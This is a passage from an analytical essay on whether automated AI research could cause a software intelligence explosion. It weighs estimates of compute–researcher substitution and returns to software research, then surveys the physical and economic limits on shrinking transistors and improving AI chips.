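They then tried to measure σ at four AI laboratories: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from chip rental prices.

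Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The size of the shift reveals how easily one can replace the other:

**ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant**

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee. On this specification, σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes and a software explosion looks possible.

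In their other specification, researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of one experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is below the minimum the theory allows but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

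Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. (Epoch's 90 per cent figure suggests a very different split, perhaps because it counts only final runs as training.) Getting the level wrong would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over time would distort both. It would distort the second specification most, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, even though the aim was to measure how laboratories trade researchers against experiments.

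The first specification has better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have made no difference to σ. Instead, it changed the answer completely. Whitfill and Wu report that their results stayed qualitatively similar across several checks, but in one of them, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the critical value of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research output at roughly 300 times its starting level.

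The evidence therefore cannot rule out either a ceiling so low that software gains would matter little or no ceiling at all. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

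### Learning from smaller experiments

Smaller experiments might ease the compute bottleneck. If researchers can predict results for a full-sized model from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second specification but treat it as a constant, so it gives a one-time gain and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, so that the number of useful tests they could run on the same chips kept rising.

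Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in ever larger models. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones using scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training. More research could improve those extrapolations, though nobody has published data showing how far this can go.

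### Returns to software research

Even if compute did not limit experiments, an intelligence explosion would require software improvements to speed up research enough that further improvements come faster. The usual measure is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one and slows down if it is below one.

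Forethought reports that Epoch's estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) puts the figure at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these estimates with others by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one.

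| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above one, but only the one for language models has a range that excludes values below one. Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's figures that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the returns stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress.

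Many papers call this ratio r, which is easy to confuse with the exponent r in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r. The ratio equals λ/β, and the exponent on fixed chips equals 1 + λ − β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. If the ratio is 3.5, the top of Epoch's range, and λ is 0.8, then β is about 0.23 and the exponent is about 1.57. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, A becomes infinite after three and a half years. Mistakenly using 3.5 as the exponent would shorten that to less than ten months.

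The historical ratios are also an imperfect guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, because laboratories were adding compute as well as researchers during the years the ratios cover. If the added compute caused part of the improvement in software, the same research effort would achieve less once the stock of chips stopped growing.

### How much software progress came from more compute

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of progress in language-model software. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. If researchers could have achieved this on a fixed stock of chips, software would seem to be an excellent substitute for hardware.

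In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They built small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted total gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older kind of neural network that dominated language modelling before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, they accounted for less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

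Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, beat the LSTM by a wider margin the more computation both received. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that it would need 352 times as much as an early Transformer. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, multiplied the saving by another 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total gain in efficiency was 3,360 times. The two changes that depend on size account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

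Much of what looked like a stream of new inventions may therefore have been one or two old inventions yielding larger gains as training budgets grew. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, better algorithms might give only about a 20-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

Critics can use this finding to restore the argument from energy. Software efficiency and power are separate factors in the identity for effective compute. But if better software helps mainly on larger machines, capping the power supply also slows the growth of software efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and list energy constraints and chip supply among the limits that could substantially slow progress in algorithms.

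Progress would be slower on fixed compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the same research. Measured on training runs that grew over time, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For a training run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Gundlach's later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, put progress with model size and data held fixed at about 1.6 times a year, or a doubling roughly every 18 months.

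Those rates would change the estimates of returns. Tadepalli puts the growth of staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4 times a year since late 2022. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of staff gives a rough value for the ratio:

| Time for software efficiency to double | Implied returns |
|---|---|
| 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 |
| 13 months (Forethought, fixed compute) | 0.7 |
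| 18 months (Gundlach, fixed size and data) | 0.5 |

On the usual figure, software research produces large enough gains to sustain its own acceleration, but on both fixed-compute figures it does not. The calculation is rough because staff may have grown more slowly in the earlier years, which would raise all three values. Still, it suggests that the case for a software explosion depends heavily on whether past progress could have happened without more computing power.

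The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so their figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. They tested few ways of tuning the LSTM, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They also studied only pretraining, and only up to 2023, so their results leave out the large gains made since then by training models to reason at length before answering.

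### Could research adapt to fixed chips?

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of software that depends on compute. Capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A above 10 has no effect unless T also grows. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore discover better algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them.

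They also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they were building large machines. A laboratory that expects ten times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that only help on this year's chips. If AI systems had to improve themselves on fixed hardware, they would look for different methods, much as university researchers with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The hypothesis is reasonable, but past data provide little evidence about what researchers would have found had they looked elsewhere.

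The dependence on size also makes it harder to learn from small experiments. An invention that helps mainly in large models looks unimpressive in small ones. Researchers restricted to small tests could have discarded the Transformer, or some successor to it, as a minor improvement. To avoid this, they would have to test promising ideas at several sizes and project the trend, which uses more compute than a single small test.

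Forethought argues that the same evidence could make an explosion more likely later. If larger machines make new kinds of algorithm possible, there might be far more to discover in a software explosion that begins after another decade of hardware construction than in one that begins now. The later explosion would need no new hardware itself, but it would depend on a great deal of hardware built earlier.

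### Whether today's feedback loops sustain themselves

Laboratories already use AI to improve AI, so researchers can partly measure how strong this feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. To test for it, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

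In their calculation, they set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, which works out at roughly 15 per cent per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research output by about 15 per cent.

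The actual figure appears to be below the 15 per cent threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made software engineers any faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required a gain of more than nine times.

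Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. Research also needs compute as well as labour, so speeding up people's own tasks by a given factor raises total research output by less than that factor. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect each new point to be worth more than the last. They conclude that the loop does not currently sustain itself but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

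A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating this trend. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts also compete. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If AI agents stall once they run out of easy ideas, running a million of them is far less useful than hiring a million researchers. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and better models may stall later.

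Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI accelerates one part of the work until another part limits progress. If a computation has two necessary steps that each take half the time, making one a thousand times faster only about halves the total. AI might rapidly improve the programs that carry out arithmetic on chips, but a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

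In a study dated October 2026, Tadepalli examines whether the loop could sustain itself in the long run as AI takes over more of the research. The study separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. On fixed chips, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans slow the rest, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without any growth in the total supply of AI labour.

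Tadepalli estimated the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The efficiency figure compares software that becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year with staff that grows about 2.4 times. It is so close to 1 that small errors can change the outcome. In simulations that drew each input from its plausible range, an explosion followed 49 per cent of the time. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

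Tadepalli warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it does not account for the main objection to a software explosion. Including those shortages could only lower the figure.

### The ceiling set by fixed hardware

Software cannot improve for ever on the same machines, even if research is cheap and experiments are plentiful. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), who defend the possibility of a software explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give two reasons. Fixed hardware limits the speed of improvement, because signals take time to cross a machine and no improvement can take effect faster than the machine can implement it. It also limits how good the software can become. A memory of n bits can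 hold only 2^n different patterns, so a given stock of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, the returns to further research must fall below one, however high they started.

Eth and Davidson accept that progress might stall well before this, but they see no good reason to expect the ceiling to lie just above human ability. Humans were presumably the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which does not make them the most intelligent beings possible. People also differ widely in ability, and humanity as a whole still gains from larger numbers and greater specialisation. The first AI systems able to replace human researchers will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain does while growing up, which suggests that much better training methods exist. Once software could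 improve no further, effective compute could grow only through better chips, more chips or more power.

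## How close are transistors to the size of atoms?

For decades, chipmakers improved their chips mainly by making transistors smaller. Transistors are still much larger than atoms, but leakage, resistance and cost already make them hard to shrink. According to the argument from atoms, there is almost no room left to shrink them. In one of the newest manufacturing processes, however, the gate, the part of a transistor that does the switching, is about 26 silicon lattice spacings long. A lattice spacing is the distance over which the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats, 0.543 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A whole transistor, with its share of contacts and wiring, covers an area at least 100 spacings across.

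### How a transistor switches

Current in a transistor runs through a strip of silicon, the channel, from a contact called the source to another called the drain. A thin insulator separates the channel from a third electrode, the gate. In an n-type transistor, an energy barrier in the channel holds back nearly all the electrons in the source. A positive voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and current flows. CMOS, the technology used in almost all chips today, pairs n-type transistors with p-type ones that switch the opposite way, so each pair draws very little current except while switching.

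A good transistor switches quickly and passes a lot of current when on and very little when off (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Shrinking a transistor makes it harder to turn the current off, because when the source and drain are close together, the drain's voltage also lowers the barrier to current between them, and the gate loses control.

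To limit leakage, engineers have wrapped the gate around more of the channel. Until about 2012, the gate lay on top of a flat channel, and according to SemiWiki, it could not be shorter than roughly 30 nm without leaking too much current. In the next design, the FinFET, the gate covers three sides of an upright silicon fin. In the newest, "gate-all-around" transistors, the gate surrounds a stack of horizontal sheets, each about 5 nm thick.

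### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law covers cost as well as numbers. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, explains that each two-year doubling was supposed to bring a matching fall in the cost of a transistor. Dennard scaling, a theory that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974, explained why packing in more transistors did not make chips hotter. It starts from two relations:

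- energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²
- heat per unit area = transistors per unit area × energy per switch × switches per second

A transistor's capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, shrinks as the transistor does. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The effect on heat depends on the voltage and the clock speed, which sets how often transistors switch.

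| | Voltage also falls 1.4 times | Voltage stays the same | Voltage and clock speed stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The first column shows Dennard scaling, in which each generation brought twice as many transistors and a faster clock for the same heat. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* puts the growth of computing power from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s at 50 per cent a year, which compounds to more than a thousandfold.

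Dennard scaling failed because voltage could not keep falling. Electrons have random thermal energy, and the fraction with enough to cross a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. To cut that fraction to a tenth, the barrier must rise by kT × ln 10, which is about 0.06 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.) At best, each millivolt on the gate moves the barrier by a thousandth of an electronvolt, so the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts for every tenfold change in current, however small the transistor.

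For a transistor's off current to be a millionth of its on current, the gate voltage must swing by at least 360 millivolts, plus a margin for fast switching. Moving the turn-on voltage 180 millivolts closer to zero makes the transistor leak a thousand times as much. By the mid-2000s, supply voltages had fallen to a little over one volt, and designers could not lower them much further without excessive leakage. Intel's newest process still supports supply voltages of 0.4, 0.75 and 1.1 volts.

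With voltage nearly fixed, faster clocks meant more heat. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. Chips of the "45 nm" generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, not the 10 that forecasters had expected. Instead of raising clock speeds, manufacturers put several slower processors on each chip. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation if every transistor is in use (last column of the table), so designers also had to leave part of the chip idle at any moment.

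The 60-millivolt limit comes from physics, but it applies only to switches that work by raising and lowering a thermal barrier. It falls as the switch is cooled, to about 15 millivolts in liquid nitrogen. Switches in which the gate controls quantum tunnelling can in principle avoid it.

### What "2 nm" means

Apple announced a phone processor in September 2026 that it described as using 2-nanometre technology. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* (2026) explains that this figure is a label for a manufacturing generation and that nothing in the transistor measures 2 nm. When transistors were flat, the label tracked the length of the gate. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, it stopped doing so with the "22 nm" and "28 nm" generation. Since then, companies have kept lowering the number with each new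 process.

The labels are not comparable between companies either. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives density estimates by the analysts TechInsights for three "2 nm"-class processes. By these estimates, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, fits 313 million transistors into a square millimetre, Intel 238 million and Samsung 231 million.

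TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A both entered volume production in the second half of 2025. TSMC discloses few dimensions, so Intel's process is the better example. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) gives the pitches and cell height used below. The gate length comes from the names of the ready-made circuit libraries that Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, sells for 18A.

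| Feature of Intel 18A | Size | Silicon lattice spacings |
|---|---|---|
| Gate length | 14 nm | 26 |
| Wire pitch, lowest layer | 32 nm | 59 |
| Gate pitch | 50 nm | 92 |
| Height of the smallest logic cell | 160 nm | 295 |

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one gate or wire to the centre of the next. Designers build circuits from rows of logic cells, which are standard blocks of a few transistors. Cell height multiplied by gate pitch is therefore a common measure of the area logic takes up.

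Two generations before 18A, Intel's gate pitch was already 50 nm, and its lowest wires were closer together than they are now, at 30 nm. Yet 18A fits about 1.3 times as much logic into the same area as its predecessor, because Intel made the cells shorter. The follow-up process, 18A-P, is no denser, but Intel (2026) claims that it uses 18 per cent less power at the same performance.

### Electrons that cross barriers

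An electron has a small chance of getting through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. The chance falls exponentially with the thickness of the barrier, so making the barrier slightly thinner can cause a large leak.

The gate insulator was the first part to run into this problem. By the time of Markov's review, it was only a few atoms thick, so a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. The original insulator, silicon dioxide, lets roughly ten times as much current through when it is made 0.2 nm thinner, about the width of an atom. From 2007, chipmakers switched to hafnium-based insulators, which give the gate the same control over the channel at several times the thickness. This solved the immediate problem, but the new insulators also leak too much below a certain thickness.

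Electrons can also tunnel straight from the source to the drain. For a simple rectangular barrier, the chance is about:

**P = e^(−2L√(2mE)/ħ)**

L is the length of the barrier, E its height, m the effective mass of the electron in silicon, and ħ the reduced Planck constant. This example uses a barrier height of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass 0.19 times that of a free electron. At room temperature, heat carries about one electron in 110,000 over such a barrier, whatever its length.

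| Barrier length | Chance of tunnelling through |
|---|---|
| 14 nm | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 5 nm | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 nm | about 1 in 1,500 |

Tunnelling is negligible at today's gate length, overtakes thermal leakage at just under 5 nm, and grows very quickly as the gate shrinks further. These figures are rough because they assume a rectangular barrier, which a real transistor doesn't have. They suggest that silicon gates could shrink to about a third of their present length before tunnelling became the main source of leakage.

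### Too few atoms to average out

Manufacturers change the electrical properties of silicon by adding small numbers of other atoms, called dopants. A typical concentration for the channel of an older transistor is one dopant for every 50,000 silicon atoms. A channel 14 nm long, 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick contains about 100,000 silicon atoms, so it would hold two dopants on average. Because dopants land at random, about one in seven such channels would have none, and another one in seven would have four or more. Billions of transistors meant to be identical would therefore turn on at different voltages.

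Chipmakers avoided this problem by leaving the channel almost free of dopants and setting the turn-on voltage with thin layers of other materials near the gate. Intel's 18A process offers eight turn-on voltages without changing the transistor's dimensions. But other variations remain, such as in thickness. If a sheet of silicon is nine lattice spacings thick, one extra spacing makes it 11 per cent thicker.

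### Wires and memory cells

The wires that connect transistors perform worse as they shrink. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per unit length. If the wire also becomes half as long, its total resistance doubles and its capacitance roughly halves, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, even though the transistors at each end are faster. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, the signal takes about four times as long. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nm between collisions, so in a narrower wire they keep hitting the sides, which raises the resistance further. This affects the lowest wires in 18A, which are about 16 nm wide.

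Markov wrote that copper wires can be fast or dense, but not both. Chipmakers have responded with more layers of wiring, thicker wires for long distances, and new metals. TSMC used a different form of tungsten wiring in N2, which lowered the resistance of the gate contact by 55 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). Intel moved the power wires to the back of the chip, which made room at the front. This allowed the pitch of the lowest wires to widen from 30 to 32 nm, and still raised density by 8 to 10 per cent. At a conference in June, Intel (2026) presented experimental ruthenium wires with up to 35 per cent less capacitance than copper ones.

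On-chip memory has shrunk even less than logic. Static memory, or SRAM, stores each bit in a cell that normally has six transistors. In TSMC's "5 nm" process, from 2020, the cell covered 0.021 square micrometres. It was no smaller in the "3 nm" generation, and Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175 for N2. The same area therefore holds 20 per cent more memory after about five years. At that pace, doubling would take 19 years. SRAM cells are already tightly laid out, and random variation harms them more because their transistors must match closely. James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the layout changes that recovered some of the lost density in logic did not help SRAM. AI processors need a lot of on-chip memory, so estimates based on logic density alone overstate how much more will fit on them.

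### Printing smaller patterns

Manufacturers print circuits with light, and the finest line they can print in one exposure is roughly:

**line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the printing method. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Its standard machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print lines 13 nm wide, at a pitch of 26 nm. Its newer ones have an aperture of 0.55 and print lines 8 nm wide, at a pitch of 16 nm. With the same k, the aperture of 0.75 that ASML has considered would give lines just under 6 nm wide.

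Manufacturers can print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use. Markov describes how they used light with a wavelength of 193 nm up to the "14 nm" generation by distorting the masks, the stencils for the pattern, so that the blurred image came out right. They can also print a dense pattern in several passes, but each pass needs another mask and more processing. James reports that repeated exposures raised the cost of TSMC's "3 nm" chips. By keeping its lowest wires further apart, Intel could print them in a single pass, which saved up to 44 per cent of the masks at two of the lowest layers.

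According to Kressel, the cost of making each transistor has started to rise, and a new factory costs more than $10 billion. If each smaller transistor costs more, a company with a fixed budget may get more computation from a larger number of older chips. Transistors could therefore stop shrinking for economic reasons before any physical barrier makes further shrinking impossible.

### Laboratory transistors near the atomic scale

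Researchers have built far smaller transistors than any factory can. In 2012, a group led by Michelle Simmons at the University of New South Wales made one in which current passed through a single phosphorus atom. They prepared the spot for the atom with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope and positioned it to within one lattice site. The energy levels they measured matched those of a lone phosphorus atom in silicon. The device worked only at a fraction of a degree above absolute zero, and its electrodes were many times larger than the atom. Placing atoms one at a time is also too slow to make transistors by the billion.

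In 2016, Ali Javey's group at Berkeley made a transistor whose gate was a carbon nanotube 1 nm wide. The channel was molybdenum disulphide, which forms sheets a few atoms thick and in which electrons tunnel less easily than in silicon. At room temperature, the on current was about a million times the off current, and the gate needed about 65 millivolts per tenfold change in current, close to the limit of 60. In 2022, Tian-Ling Ren's group at Tsinghua University used the edge of a sheet of graphene, 0.34 nm thick, as a gate. That device needed at least 117 millivolts per tenfold change, and its on current was about 100,000 times its off current. Both groups assembled their devices from nanotubes, flakes or sheets by methods that do not carry over to mass production. In both devices, the source and drain were much further apart than the gate was long.

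The distance between source and drain matters more for density than the length of the gate. In Intel's 18A, the gate takes up only 14 nm of the 50 nm pitch. The other 36 nm holds the contacts and the insulating spacers beside the gate. Shrinking the gate to zero length would raise density by a factor of only 1.4 if nothing else changed. SemiWiki expects contacts and spacers to shrink only slightly, because narrower ones have worse electrical properties. It estimates that channels made of materials like molybdenum disulphide would allow gates of about 5 nm and a pitch of about 30 nm.

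Some laboratory work is closer to production. Intel has built silicon gate-all-around transistors with 6 nm gates. Semiconductor Digest lists sheets 5.5, 3.1 and 1.7 nm thick, and Lammers reports that thinning the sheets to 3 nm did not slow the electrons, but that the surfaces slowed them in thinner sheets. Intel (2023) also announced the first p-type transistor with a two-dimensional channel on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size factories use. It described these devices as prototypes.

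### What chipmakers plan

Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with most large manufacturers, published a new roadmap in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) gives the dimensions of each generation. The last column is calculated from gate pitch and cell height.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density relative to N2 |
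|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The gate pitch stops shrinking in 2030 and stays at 42 nm for at least five years. From A7 onwards, imec expects cells to get shorter largely because manufacturers will stack n-type and p-type transistors instead of placing them side by side. Channels of two-dimensional material appear only in the generation after A3, around 2041.

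Manufacturers' plans for the next few years are similarly modest. TSMC promises that its A14 process, due to enter production in 2028, will have over 20 per cent more logic density than N2. At that pace, density would double about every 11 years, close to the ten years that Kressel reports from industry sources. Intel's research devices with stacked transistors have a gate pitch of 45 nm, only 10 per cent smaller than the company's present pitch.

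The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast published by the engineering society IEEE, is more pessimistic. Soft Machines reports that the 2023 edition predicts stacked pairs of transistors will arrive in 2031 and dimensions will stop shrinking after that. Any further gain in density would have to come from adding more layers of circuits.

When roadmaps have been wrong, they have usually been too optimistic. An earlier imec roadmap, described in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*, predicted that wires would reach a final pitch of 12 to 16 nm in 2030, but the new one lists that range for the 2038 generation. Forecasts of slower shrinkage were more accurate. IRDS (2016) predicted that dimensions would level off around 2024. A related white paper, summarised in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, predicted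 that gate lengths would stop shrinking at about 12 nm, with no room left for the contacts. That was close to what happened, as gates are at 14 nm and Intel's pitch has not changed for three generations.

### How many doublings are left

Imec's figures imply 1.7 doublings of logic density between now and 2038, but part of that comes from stacking. Multiplying the gate pitch by the wire pitch isolates the effect of shrinking. Soft Machines uses this product as a measure of the smallest possible transistor. Between N2 and A3, the gate pitch falls from 48 to 39 nm, and Always Be Curious reports that the wire pitch falls from 22 nm to between 12 and 16 nm. The area therefore shrinks by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, equivalent to 0.8 to 1.2 doublings of density.

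According to Markov, atomic spacing limits even radical devices to about one per nanometre. At TSMC's density, a transistor now takes up about 3,200 square nanometres, so reaching one per square nanometre on a flat chip would take a further 11 or 12 doublings. Nobody has a design for such a chip, and even the single-atom transistor takes up far more than a square nanometre once its electrodes are included.

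| Basis for the estimate | Doublings left | By |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's plan for A14 | at least 0.3 | 2028 |
| Imec's gate and wire pitches (shrinking alone) | 0.8–1.2 | 2038 |
| Imec's cell sizes (including stacked transistors) | 1.7 | 2038 |
| One transistor per square nanometre | 11–12 | no known route |

Shrinking alone can therefore deliver only about one more doubling over roughly twelve years, a period in which Moore's law would once have delivered six. The argument from atoms is right that silicon transistors can't shrink much further, but its usual explanation, that they have reached the size of atoms, is wrong because they are still about 100 times as wide. The limit comes from contacts, wires and memory cells, which stop working well or cost too much long before they are a few atoms across.

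## Can chips keep improving once transistors stop shrinking?

Chips can do more arithmetic per joule without smaller transistors, and most of the recent improvement in AI processors came from other changes. In 2024, the fastest AI chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, did about 5,000 times as much arithmetic per second as its 2012 counterpart. Nvidia's chief scientist attributes only a factor of three of that gain to better transistors. But engineers can make several of the other changes only once or twice. After that, large gains would need different kinds of hardware, such as the three-dimensional computing that Kurzweil expected to follow silicon chips.

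### Kurzweil's five technologies

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines of the 20th century by how many calculations per second a thousand dollars bought. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he gave the doubling time as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001, when he was writing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over as the sixth technology.

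The chart shows that computing kept getting cheaper when one technology replaced another, but it relies on a single technology more than the list of five suggests. At Kurzweil's rates, there were about 21 doublings from 1910 to 1966 and 35 in the next 35 years, if each of those took a year. So more than 60 per cent of the doublings came in the era of the integrated circuit, when transistors were shrinking. The chart also measures cost, and a machine can get cheaper without using less energy.

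The chart also doesn't show that a replacement will be ready when the old technology stops improving. In the past, one was. Engineers had vacuum tubes decades before anyone built a computer from relays. Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, and companies were selling transistor computers about ten years later. Integrated circuits took less than ten years to get from the laboratory into computers. But researchers made the first carbon nanotube transistors in 1998, and 28 years later nanotube processors are still laboratory devices.

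### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia first designed for video games. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has analysed the sources of their improvement. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) explains a thousandfold gain over ten years, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to 12 years, from the K20X of 2012 to the B200 of 2024.

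| Source | Gain in speed, 2012–2024 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | × 32 | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions | × 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Smaller transistors | × 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | × 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon per package | × 2 | 1.0 |
| Together | × 4,800 | 12.2 |

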